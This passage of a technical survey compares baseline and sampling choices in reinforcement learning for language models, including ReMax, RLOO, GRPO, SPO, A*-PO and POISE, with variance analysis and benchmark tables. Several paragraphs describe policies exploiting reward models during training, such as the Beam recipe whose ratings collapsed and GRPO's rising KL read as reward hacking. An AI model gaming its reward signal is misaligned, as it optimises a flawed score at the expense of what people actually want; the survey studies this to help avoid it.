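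p < 1/2 + r₂ / (2(r₁ − r₂)).

The main text prints r₁ in the numerator, but the proof in the appendix gives r₂. With rewards of 1 and 0.2, the greedy baseline helps until the better answer reaches a probability of 62.5%, after which it makes the gradient noisier. Using the exact prompt value as the baseline also stops helping when one answer dominates, though at a higher probability. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra noise may even be useful, since it slows training when the model is already good and at risk of over-optimising the reward model. That seems a poor reason to want noise, because a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop would limit over-optimisation deliberately.

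### What the second generation costs

A ReMax step needs two generations and one training pass. Li and colleagues count a PPO step as one generation and two training passes, because PPO also trains the critic. ReMax should therefore be faster whenever generating a response takes less time than a training pass.

The memory saving is clear. When PPO trains a model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and its training data take up 46% of GPU memory, while the reward model takes only 4%. On four GPUs with 80 GB each, PPO could train Llama-2-7B only by offloading, which moves the optimiser's data out of GPU memory and slows every update. ReMax fitted without it. Li and colleagues measured these times for one epoch of 33,000 samples, each 512 tokens long:

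| Setting | Largest batch | Generation per batch | Training pass per batch | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, offloading | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| ReMax, offloading | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| ReMax, no offloading | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |

The 1.6-fold speed-up they report compares the first row with the last. When both methods use offloading, the speed-up is about 1.45-fold. ReMax is faster mostly because it uses less memory, so on a larger machine the speed-up might disappear altogether. Without offloading, one generation took 4.6 seconds and one training pass 4.0, so by their formula PPO would need 12.6 seconds for a batch of that size and ReMax 13.2.

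A more useful comparison today is with RLOO at K = 2, which also generates two responses and needs no critic. It trains on both, so its training pass takes twice as much work. At the speeds in the last row, a batch would take 17.2 seconds, 30% longer than with ReMax. Let s² be the variance of the reward on a prompt and d the distance between the greedy response's reward and the prompt value. If the size of ∇log π is unrelated to the reward, the within-prompt variance is proportional to s² + d² for ReMax and to s² for RLOO. ReMax is therefore noisier unless the greedy response scores exactly the average, in which case the two are equal. For equal compute time, ReMax still has lower variance if d is less than about 0.55 times s. This advantage shrinks when generation takes most of the time, as it does for long responses, because RLOO's extra training work then adds proportionally less to the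 total.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH and had GPT-4 compare its responses to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. ReMax won 81.4% of the comparisons, and the better of PPO and DPO won 78.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the lead is at most weak evidence that ReMax is better. Starting from a model already trained with DPO raised the result to 84.7%. PPO's training reward was close to ReMax's, which is another reason to doubt the very poor PPO results in the 2024 comparison. None of these experiments included a method that trains on several responses per prompt.

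### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 result that has aged worst is the gap between one response and several. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, with a reward model that had learned from about 700,000 human preference pairs. Their one-response method takes the mean and standard deviation of rewards over the current batch. They compared it with GRPO, RLOO and ReMax on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

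| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

Hu and colleagues call the top two scores "statistically tied" but give no confidence intervals. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a win rate near 47% would have a standard error of about two points, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that. GRPO and RLOO both use four responses but differ by 2.2 points, while GRPO and the one-response method differ by 0.1. Either the details of the algorithm matter more than K, or the benchmark is too noisy to rank any of them.

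Hu and colleagues conclude that group sampling is unnecessary for general tasks and "may even be suboptimal". Calling it unnecessary is reasonable for this model and reward model. The claim that it may be suboptimal relies on a per-token score, the win rate divided by response length, which favours their method because its responses are 3% shorter than GRPO's. This score doesn't measure how much people like an answer, though shorter responses of equal quality are a benefit.

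The methods also differ in more than K. They use different baselines, scale their advantages differently, and in some cases apply the KL penalty differently. Hu and colleagues also don't report how many responses each run generated. If every method went through the 20,000 prompts once, the one-response run matched GRPO with a quarter of the responses. If every method generated the same number of responses, the result is closer to what the variance formulas predict, with wider prompt coverage roughly making up for a cruder baseline.

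The batch mean's strong result is a little surprising, because the reward model's scores may have a different offset on each prompt. Perhaps the offsets were small for this reward model, or the large batch averaged them out. Hu and colleagues say batches of 1,024 or more are typical for this method. Either way, the seven-point gap between REINFORCE and RLOO in 2024 now seems due more to a stale baseline than to sampling one response.

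Most recent preference work nevertheless samples a group of responses per prompt. *Aligning to What?* (2025) uses RLOO with two responses on HH prompts. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) uses GRPO with four prompts per batch and eight responses to each. With so few prompts, a batch mean would be a very unreliable baseline, so the group is necessary.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, also draws eight responses per prompt. Each update trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 responses to 16 prompts, which another language model scores against a rubric. Training for 1,000 updates takes 128,000 responses and about 16,000 prompts, roughly half of the 30,823 available. With one response per prompt, the same number of responses would have covered the whole dataset about four times. These papers don't test their choice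 of group size, so they show what is customary but not what works best.

Other changes to the algorithm can also affect preference results. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPPO, which changes the limit on how far an update may move the policy, raised reward-model scores faster than GRPO on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The Qwen model reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. If a comparison of group sizes also changes the update rule, one could easily attribute an effect like this to K.

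A study would settle the question if it varied only K, kept the algorithm and the total number of responses fixed, and had people or a separate judge evaluate the results. Neither the 2024 comparison nor REINFORCE++ did this.

### How preference scores differ from right-or-wrong rewards

Reward models usually give graded scores, so even two responses to a prompt will almost always differ in reward. This makes small groups more practical in preference training than in mathematics. With right-or-wrong rewards, two responses often get the same reward, which gives RLOO and GRPO no learning signal. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, two responses get different rewards only 18% of the time. Lambert recommends checking whether the rewards within groups differ before training on them. Preference training can have the same problem when a judge uses a coarse scale, such as the scores from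 1 to 5 in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, because several responses may get the same score.

A difference in score may be meaningless, however, and GRPO hides its size by dividing by the standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages as four with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Advantages can't exceed √(K − 1), which is 1.7 for a group of four, although Hu and colleagues warn that they explode when a group's scores are nearly equal. The problem is that trivial differences count as much as large ones, so a group of equally good responses trains the model to follow any small bias in the reward model. RLOO leaves the differences at their original size.

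Sampling a group of responses per prompt can also cancel some of a judge's errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes preference training with GRPO in which a language model compares each response with a fixed "anchor" response. Such judges often favour whichever response comes first. The developers kept the order the same for all responses to a prompt, so that this bias shifted all the group's scores together and disappeared when GRPO subtracted their mean. With one response per prompt and a batch-average baseline, the bias would stay in the advantage as noise. Judging each response in both orders could remove it, but would double the number of judgements.

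They also found comparisons more useful than separate scores, which fell within about a quarter of the reward range for each group. Using the judge's internal preference strength as the reward failed because it saturated, giving nearly the maximum reward for slight or non-existent improvements. Drawing more responses would not fix either problem, since the fault is in the score itself.

The same is true of errors that a reward model makes consistently. Let g be the gradient that would make responses better liked and h the gradient of the average reward-model score. The expected squared error of an update, measured against g, is

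‖h − g‖² + variance of the update.

More responses reduce the second term but not the first. If the reward model overrates long answers, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how to make answers longer. Random errors are less harmful because they average out. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 to the reward model's outputs, and RLOO lost much less reward than RAFT at the two higher levels. But noise that averages zero doesn't change h, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that recur every time the model writes a certain kind of response. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study over-optimisation.

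A better reward model can improve the policy without any change in sampling. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains the reward model to be less sensitive to chance features of its preference data. Policies trained with GRPO on this reward model beat those trained with GRPO on an ordinary one at every sampling temperature tested, with a peak win rate of 77%. Policies trained with PPO generally benefited too.

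Over-optimisation occurs when training continues past the point where the reward model is a reliable guide. Li and colleagues saw signs of it when they used ReMax to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, which began with a 92.8% win rate on AlpacaEval. Across three sources of prompts, the win rate rose to between 94.3% and 94.4% with 10,000 prompts, but was only between 92.8% and 93.1% with 40,000. Each drop is small enough to be partly chance, but it occurred with all three sources. The extra generation therefore did not improve the model.

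The first training recipe for Beam failed more severely. Its ratings on the developers' own comparison benchmark peaked early, then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The final recipe subtracted a penalty for response length to counteract the reward model's bias toward long responses, and its ratings rose throughout training.

A method that estimates the gradient more accurately can reach this point in fewer updates. In REINFORCE++, GRPO's reward rose quickly and so did its KL divergence from the reference model, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. The one-response method's reward rose more steadily, and its model stayed much closer to the reference. But the two models finished with almost the same benchmark score, so the larger divergence had not visibly harmed GRPO's answers. The methods also penalise KL differently, which could explain the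 larger divergence just as well as group size.

For this reason, training reward is a poor way to choose K. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* trains on one reward model and evaluates with another, stronger one, which at least exposes exploits that work only on the first. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its automatic ratings with human preferences. Beam's predicted win rate against GLM 5.2, another language model, was 56.5%, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons.

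## One response with a stored success rate for each prompt

Training usually goes over the same prompts several times, so results from earlier passes can provide a baseline for a single new response. Xu and Ding's Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) does this by storing, for each prompt, an estimate of the current model's success rate, V(x), and comparing each new response with it. The evidence in this section comes from tasks with verifiable rewards, mostly mathematics and tool use, and not from human preferences.

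### How SPO updates its estimate

SPO keeps two numbers for each prompt, α and β, which act as counts of recent successes and failures. The stored success rate is v = α/(α + β). Before training, the initial model writes eight responses to each prompt. If two of them are right, v starts at 0.25, and SPO sets α = 2 and β = 6. Each visit to the prompt then has three steps:

1. The current model writes one response, and the verifier returns a reward r of 1 or 0.
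2. The advantage is r − v, where v is the stored rate from before this response. The old rate cannot depend on the new response, so it adds no bias.
3. SPO multiplies both counts by a discount ρ and adds the new result: α becomes ρα + r, and β becomes ρβ + (1 − r).

The discount makes the estimate forget faster when the model has changed more. It is ρ = 2^(−D/D_half), where D is the KL divergence between the current model and the one that last answered this prompt, and D_half is a constant that sets the rate of forgetting. Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96. Suppose the model changes a lot before the first visit, little before the second and moderately before the third:

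| Visit | Stored rate before | Reward | Advantage | ρ | New α | New β | Stored rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | +0.750 | 0.875 | 2.75 | 5.25 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0 | −0.344 | 0.96 | 2.64 | 6.04 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 1 | +0.696 | 0.90 | 3.38 | 5.44 | 0.383 |

At the first visit, the estimate moves an eighth of the way from 0.25 towards the observed reward of 1. At the second visit it moves less, because SPO gives the old evidence more weight.

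If a prompt's success rate stays constant, the stored estimate eventually becomes as accurate as a plain average of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) results, which is 15 results at ρ = 0.875 and 49 at ρ = 0.96. A leave-one-out baseline needs 16 responses to average 15 rewards, so for such a prompt, SPO at ρ = 0.875 can get an equally accurate baseline while sampling only one response. For graded rewards, SPO can store a moving average of the reward instead of two counts. With a reward model, subtracting this average would also cancel any offset the model adds to all responses to a prompt.

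### Normalising advantages and choosing prompts

After each batch, SPO subtracts the batch's mean advantage from every advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the first advantage in the table becomes 1.75. Unlike GRPO's division, this one does not change the prompts' relative weights, because every prompt has the same divisor. Subtracting the mean also corrects part of the error in old estimates. If the model has improved by ten percentage points on every prompt since SPO last updated its estimates, the advantages are 0.1 too high on average, and the subtraction removes the excess.

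The subtraction works less well when responses differ in length. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPO++* that SPO centres the advantages over responses but averages the loss over tokens. If a correct response of 100 tokens has an advantage of +1 and an incorrect one of 300 tokens has −1, the mean over responses is zero but the mean over tokens is −0.5. They therefore weight each response by its number of tokens when computing the mean and standard deviation of the advantages. This should also reduce noise, because longer responses tend to have larger gradients and so count for more in the variance-minimising baseline.

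Weighting by tokens raised a combined measure of average and late reward by 10.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that a model carries out through text commands. The test covered ten training steps and three random seeds. The models were small, with 0.8 billion parameters in this test.

SPO also uses the stored rates to decide which prompts to train on. It draws each prompt with probability proportional to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the prompt's stored rate. A prompt with a stored rate of 50% gets a weight of 0.55, one at 10% gets 0.35, and one at zero gets 0.05. The algorithm doesn't correct for this uneven sampling, so it gives extra weight to prompts of middling difficulty, whereas GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives them relatively less.

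A poor initial estimate can therefore keep a useful prompt out of training. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight initial responses are wrong. The stored rate then starts at zero, and SPO draws the prompt a seventh as often as it would with the correct rate. *ThinkPrior* (2026), which studies prompt selection, lists as a limitation of stored counts that an estimate that starts too low can recover only if training returns to the prompt.

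### The comparison with GRPO

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the English problems in DAPO, a mathematics dataset. The model could call a Python interpreter up to eight times per response. Each GRPO batch had 256 prompts with eight responses each, and each SPO batch had 2,048 prompts with one response each, so both methods trained on 2,048 responses per batch. They then sampled 32 answers to each problem in five competition benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the most common answer was right (majority vote) and the percentage of all answers that were right (mean accuracy):

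| Benchmark | GRPO, majority vote | SPO, majority vote | GRPO, mean accuracy | SPO, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| AIME 25 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| BeyondAIME | 45.6 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| BRUMO 25 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| HMMT 25 | 44.2 | 47.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Average | 60.4 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 56.0 |

The headline result is SPO's 3.4-point lead over GRPO in majority voting. Its lead in mean accuracy, the training objective, is only 0.3 points, and GRPO is ahead by that measure on two of the five benchmarks. AIME 25 has 30 problems, so SPO's 4.4-point lead there in majority voting amounts to little more than one problem. SPO therefore appears to have matched GRPO at equal numbers of training responses, and it may have spread its correct answers over more problems.

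The measurements of the training signal are more informative. SPO's advantages had nearly 50% less variance than the raw rewards. Subtracting the batch mean would have left that variance unchanged, because it shifts every reward in the batch by the same amount. About half of the variation in reward must therefore have come from differences in difficulty between prompts, which stored rates can remove. In a smaller experiment scored on AIME 25, SPO did much worse without the stored rates, even though it still normalised rewards across the batch.

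Xu and Ding also report that the share of GRPO's responses in groups with identical rewards rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. These responses get zero advantage, so Xu and Ding call them wasted computation. But a stored baseline doesn't make such prompts much more useful. If the model solves a prompt 99% of the time, SPO gives a right answer an advantage of about 0.01. The saving comes mainly from drawing these prompts less often, which GRPO could also do. None of the three ablations turns off the prompt weighting, so we don't know how much it contributes to SPO's results.

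The claimed 4.35-fold increase in throughput comes from a simulation of tool-using agents whose running times vary widely. The grouped method starts six groups of eight responses and keeps the first three groups to finish, which takes 486 seconds. The ungrouped method starts 48 responses and keeps the first 24, which takes 112 seconds. These figures measure the time to fill a batch, not the total computation. If hard problems need longer responses, keeping only the first responses to finish underrepresents those problems. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting responses in this way can favour short ones.

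### Who pays for the initial estimates?

The comparison with GRPO uses equal budgets but doesn't count the eight initial responses per prompt. Xu and Ding argue that many experiments can reuse the estimates from these responses, and they share theirs so that others can skip the step. The full DAPO set has about 17,000 problems, so the initial estimates take at most 136,000 responses, about the number in 66 training batches. Each takes less compute than a training response because it needs no backward pass.

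SPO generates proportionally fewer extra responses when training returns to each prompt more often. With E visits per prompt, it generates 1 + 8/E responses for every one it trains on. On ALFWorld, Ruan and colleagues used 1,024 initial responses and 6,400 training responses, so the initial responses added 16%. On mathematics with Python, they used 12,000 and 25,600, which added 47%.

Skipping the initial responses saves compute, but in Xu and Ding's ablation, accuracy dipped early and the model never caught up with the one that had initial estimates. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) uses SPO's tracker without initial estimates. The tracker starts every prompt at the same default value and replaces it with the first reward it observes. On the second visit to a prompt, the baseline is a single old reward, about as noisy as the leave-one-out baseline in a group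 of two.

### A*-PO: a fixed estimate of the optimal value

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, also estimate a value for each prompt before training, but never update it. Their method, A*-PO, starts from the usual objective with a KL penalty of weight β. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

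where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Taking logarithms gives

β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V*(x), with V*(x) = β · log Z(x).

V*(x) is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on the prompt. Because it is computed from an average over the reference model's responses, A*-PO can estimate it before training, by default from eight responses. It then draws one response per prompt from the current model and minimises

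( β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − ( r(x, y) − V*(x) ) )².

Although this looks like a regression, it is close to REINFORCE. Differentiating the loss shows that, up to a constant factor, a gradient step follows

( r − β · log( π/π_ref ) − V* ) · ∇log π.

This is the KL-shaped reward minus a baseline, multiplied by ∇log π. When the response is sampled from the current model, A*-PO is therefore REINFORCE with a KL penalty and a fixed baseline. In that case, an error in V* adds noise to the gradient but no bias.

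Brantley and colleagues use a β of 0.5 to estimate V* and 0.001 to train the policy. At 0.001, V* would be almost exactly 1 for any prompt that the reference model sometimes solves, so right answers would get almost no credit. At 0.5, a prompt with two right answers out of eight gets a value of 0.48, whereas SPO would start it at 0.25. Results improved as they lowered the β for estimating V* from infinity, where V* equals the reference model's success rate, to 1/8. This makes sense because the baseline stays fixed while success rates rise during training.

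The performance guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, that log(π/π_ref) stays bounded, and that the reference model has some minimum chance of solving every prompt. The last assumption matters most in practice. If all eight initial responses to a prompt are wrong, V* is estimated as zero, and further wrong answers then contribute almost nothing to the update. When the true success rate is 5%, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. Dropping every prompt with eight wrong initial responses cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems, perhaps because the model was unlikely to learn from those prompts anyway.

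The reported training times include the initial responses, which makes them easier to interpret than SPO's budgets. These are the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 competition problems using four H100 GPUs:

| Method | Responses per prompt in training | Hours | Peak GPU memory | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 20.5 | 92.8% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 2 | 20.2 | 77.8% | 73.2% |
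| REBEL | 2 | 14.7 | 98.8% | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 1 | 11.0 | 76.6% | 76.2% |

A*-PO took little more than half as long as GRPO, but GRPO generated two responses per prompt instead of one and made twice as many updates. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the methods at equal numbers of responses, and two is an unusually small group for GRPO. The claimed memory saving of over 30% is relative to REBEL, a regression method that trains on pairs of responses, and applies to the smaller models. A*-PO uses almost as much memory as GRPO. In a test with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, A*-PO took 49 hours, compared with 90 for GRPO and 88 for PPO, and reached nearly the same average accuracy.

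### When the stored estimate is out of date

In Xu and Ding's smaller experiment on AIME 25, SPO outperformed A*-PO. They suggest that learning to use tools moves the policy far from the reference model, so a value computed beforehand stops being a good baseline.

SPO's stored success rate adapts slowly. Suppose a model's success rate on a prompt jumps from 30% to 80% between visits while the stored rate is still 0.30. The squared error of the baseline is 0.25 and the reward variance is 0.16, so the within-prompt noise is about 2.6 times what it would be with an exact baseline. Even a group of two responses would lower that factor to 2. At its fastest forgetting rate, SPO closes an eighth of the gap per visit on average, so about half remains after five visits. Batch centring reduces only the part of the error that other prompts share.

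The minimum discount also makes SPO slow to adjust after long gaps. SPO applies ρ once per visit, and ρ never falls below 0.875, so a prompt's old counts keep at least seven-eighths of their weight even if SPO hasn't visited it for hundreds of updates.

Ruan and colleagues instead discount each result according to how many versions of the policy have appeared since the one that produced it. In an asynchronous system, this also keeps the order in which responses finish from affecting the estimate. But it can discard too much evidence. Their mathematics run had 1,500 prompts and published a new policy after every 256 responses, so each prompt came up about once every six versions. At their discount of 0.875 per version, the evidence for a prompt eventually shrinks to the equivalent of about two or three results, which makes the baseline noisy. In the ALFWorld ablation, SPO++ without token weighting,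 which still included this change, showed no clear improvement over SPO, scoring 2.3 points higher with a standard deviation of 9.7.

Old estimates may do less harm when they are used only to choose prompts. *sGPO* (2026) uses measured success rates to filter prompts and set group sizes. In a second pass through the data, accuracy rose from 31% to about 32% with the original rates but fell to about 25% with new ones, because the new rates concentrated training on hard and unsolved problems.

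### Prompts seen once and very large datasets

If training visits each prompt only once, SPO's baseline comes entirely from the initial responses. SPO then generates nine responses per prompt in total and trains on one, while GRPO with a group of eight generates eight and trains on all of them. Without the initial responses, the stored rate is a default value, and the batch mean would be a better baseline.

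Choi and colleagues' main objection to SPO is that estimating a success rate for every prompt and every new model is "prohibitively expensive" when the dataset is large. They note that waiting for repeat visits does not help if most prompts appear only once. Eight responses for each of their 92,000 training problems would come to 736,000 responses. Their argument shows that SPO would need a lot of compute, but they did not include it in their experiments, so they did not show that it would train a worse model.

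The closest reply is Xu and Ding's earlier suggestion that researchers share their initial estimates. Sharing works for a popular combination of model and dataset, but it doesn't help a developer who trains a new model or keeps adding prompts, because the estimates describe one model's success on one set of problems. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that stored values require both repeated tasks and initial responses.

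*FADE* (2026) reports that collecting SPO's initial responses took 28.4 hours of computing on A100 GPUs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting estimates had a rank correlation with actual success of 0.61 in the first pass through the data, 0.84 in the second and 0.89 in the third. For VIP, a tracker that used almost no compute, the correlation was 0.34 in the first pass and 0.71 in the second. Most of the benefit of the initial responses therefore disappears once training has visited each prompt.

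A record shared by similar prompts could help with new ones. In *BV-Blend*, Chang, Wu and Chang (2026) cluster prompts by meaning and keep a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. The cluster's history can then be used for a new prompt, though two problems on the same subject may differ greatly in difficulty. BV-Blend combines this history with the rewards of a group of responses, and gives the history more weight when the cluster's average is more certain. Because it uses a group, it doesn't test whether the shared record is good enough for a single response. *BASIS* (2026) uses one response per prompt, but shares information across the current batch instead of storing a history.

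A*-PO also needs several reference responses for every prompt, which takes a lot of compute on large datasets. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) builds on A*-PO with a method that estimates V* during training, using groups of responses from a recent copy of the policy. This keeps the estimate current and works for new prompts, but the method no longer trains on a single response per prompt.

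## Predicting the baseline instead of sampling it

A model can learn to predict the baseline, even for a prompt that has not appeared in training, instead of computing it from other rewards, past or present. Almost all the rewards in this section come from programs that check answers, code or puzzles, so the evidence is mostly about verifiable tasks, not human preferences.

### What a critic predicts and what it costs

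PPO's critic is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of a next token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that in one pass over a finished response, the critic predicts the final reward from every position. The prediction at the end of the prompt estimates V(x), so PPO can compute an advantage from one response. The later predictions estimate the chance of success from each partial response.

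Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of a solution and 0.8 after a key step, and the final answer is correct, which earns a reward of 1. If PPO subtracts each prediction from the final reward, every token up to the end of that step gets an advantage of 0.7 and every later token gets 0.2. PPO can also credit each token with the change it causes in the prediction, so that the key step gets 0.5 and most other tokens get zero. PPO's λ setting mixes the two rules, with the first at λ = 1 and the second at λ = 0. Values below 1 introduce bias because predictions made after the token replace part of the real reward.

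Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results at λ = 1, but the closest other value they tried was 0.95, which leaves the final reward only 8% of its weight at the first token of a 50-token response. Venkatraman and colleagues got more reward with λ = 0.999888, which leaves about 40% over 8,192 tokens, than with λ = 1. Several recent methods set λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for a response of L tokens, so the final reward has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, however long the response is.

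The critic needs a forward pass over every response and a backward pass to learn from it. *S3AC* (2026) reports that this makes each policy update take 27–40% longer than with a version of GRPO. It also reports stable training with one response per prompt at 35 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and image-based reasoning.

### Why critics go wrong

Critics lost popularity partly because training with them often collapsed. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the causes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on such a set, so any failure suggests a flaw in the algorithm.

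The critic's output was unbounded, so it predicted success rates below 0 and above 1. Restricting the output to the range of the reward made training stable. The usual training target also caused problems because it contained the critic's own earlier predictions. The critic fitted this target almost perfectly while the policy remained unstable, and training the critic on the final reward alone worked better. Many implementations also divide advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. When the model solves nearly every problem, that standard deviation becomes tiny. Dividing by 0.02, for example, makes every remaining error 50 times as large.

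With these changes, training with one response per prompt matched or beat using 16 per prompt with Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. The main test used about 40,300 mathematics problems. Both methods used the same update rule and the same number of responses per update, so this is a cleaner comparison than most. However, it excludes the critic's compute, and with 16 responses per prompt, the group method trains on a sixteenth as many problems in each update.

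### POISE: a baseline from the policy's own internal states

POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation), a method from Choi and colleagues, replaces the critic with a linear regression. The policy already produces hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers, when it computes the log-probabilities needed for training. POISE averages one layer's hidden states over the last few tokens of the prompt, and again over the last few tokens of the reasoning. It adds three averages of token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were for each next token. For Qwen3-4B, this gives 5,123 numbers. A small predictor, which Choi and colleagues call a probe, estimates the prompt's success rate as a weighted sum of these numbers.

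Each update has four steps:

1. The policy writes two independent responses to every prompt, and the verifier scores both.
2. The probe predicts the success rate twice, once from each response's features.
3. The prediction from the second response becomes the baseline for the first, and the prediction from the first becomes the baseline for the second.
4. After computing the advantages, POISE refits the probe to predict each response's reward from the other's features, using recent batches as well as the current one.

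POISE needs two responses per prompt because a baseline taken from the response being scored would bias the gradient. The probe learns to predict the reward of the other response, not the one it reads. But its prediction will still tend to be higher when the response it reads is right, because confident responses are more common on easy prompts.

In the toy case from the first section, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.2, and the true gradient is 0.16. Suppose the probe predicts 0.6 from a right answer and 0.1 from a wrong one, which averages to the correct 0.2. If each prediction is used as the baseline for the response it came from, a right answer contributes (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32 and a wrong one contributes (0 − 0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.02. The average is 0.08, half the true gradient. The gradient shrinks most on prompts where the probe best distinguishes right answers from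 wrong ones, so the direction of the whole update changes too.

If the prediction comes from an independent second response, it averages 0.2 whether the first answer is right or wrong, which restores the true gradient.

Choi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the same number of responses per update for every method. These are the average accuracies on seven sets of competition problems:

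| Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | 25.8 |
| Probe on the same response | 1 | 40.7 |
| Probe on the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| Probe on the other response (POISE) | 2 | 50.1 |

The biased version lost more than nine points. The prompt-only probe adds no bias and needs only one response, but it has less information to predict from. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with measured success rates, compared with 0.83 for the probe that used the full set of features. The full probe's predictions differed from the measured rates by about 12 percentage points on average. Part of that error comes from the measurement, which used only eight responses per prompt.

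In another test, the probe had a lower average error than a separately trained large critic in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Both learned from just 4,096 examples, but the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also had a response. The result shows that a response contains a good deal of information about how hard its prompt is, but not that a linear probe would beat a large critic given the same inputs and plenty of data.

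### Measuring gradient variance directly

POISE draws two responses instead of eight because covering more prompts should make the gradient less noisy. Choi and colleagues checked this with two 20-step training runs of OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO. One run drew a single response for each of B prompts, and the other drew eight for each of B/8 prompts. Both used the same fixed baseline, the pass rate that the dataset lists for each prompt, so any difference in variance had to come from how they divided the responses among prompts.

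Computing the exact variance would take too much computation, so it was estimated from the optimiser, Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. Subtracting the square of the first average from the second gives an approximate variance for each parameter, and these were then summed over all parameters.

Eight responses per prompt gave the higher variance at every step, both on mathematics alone and on a mixture of domains, and the gap was wider on the mixture. In the variance formula, the gap between K = 1 and K = 8 is 7D/B, which should grow when the prompts are more varied. The gap between K = 1 and K = 2 is only D/B. The variance proxy mixes noise with real changes in the gradient from step to step, so its absolute size means little, but both runs share that flaw, and an inaccurate pass rate would also affect both equally.

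### POISE against RLOO and DAPO

For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues trained two models on GURU, whose problems cover mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. RLOO drew two responses per prompt, like POISE, but used each one's reward as the baseline for the other. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, drew eight. Every update used 512 responses, which came from 256 prompts for POISE and RLOO and 64 for DAPO.

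Each of these methods also had the same computing time on four H100 GPUs: two days for Qwen3-4B and six for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO. The time limit matters because DAPO generates some responses that it never trains on. PPO, with a full-sized critic, joined the comparison with the same number of responses per update. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
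|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

RLOO and POISE differ only in the baseline, so POISE's better baseline accounts for its lead of 1.7 points on one model and 1.6 on the other. POISE also had lower variance, as measured by the same Adam proxy, throughout training on Qwen3-4B.

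RLOO with two responses scored roughly the same as DAPO with eight, although RLOO's baseline is much noisier. If the scores matched because the two methods had equal gradient variance, the formulas would give D = W₀/7, a lot of disagreement between prompts. But DAPO also filters prompts and rescales advantages, so these scores don't give a reliable estimate of D.

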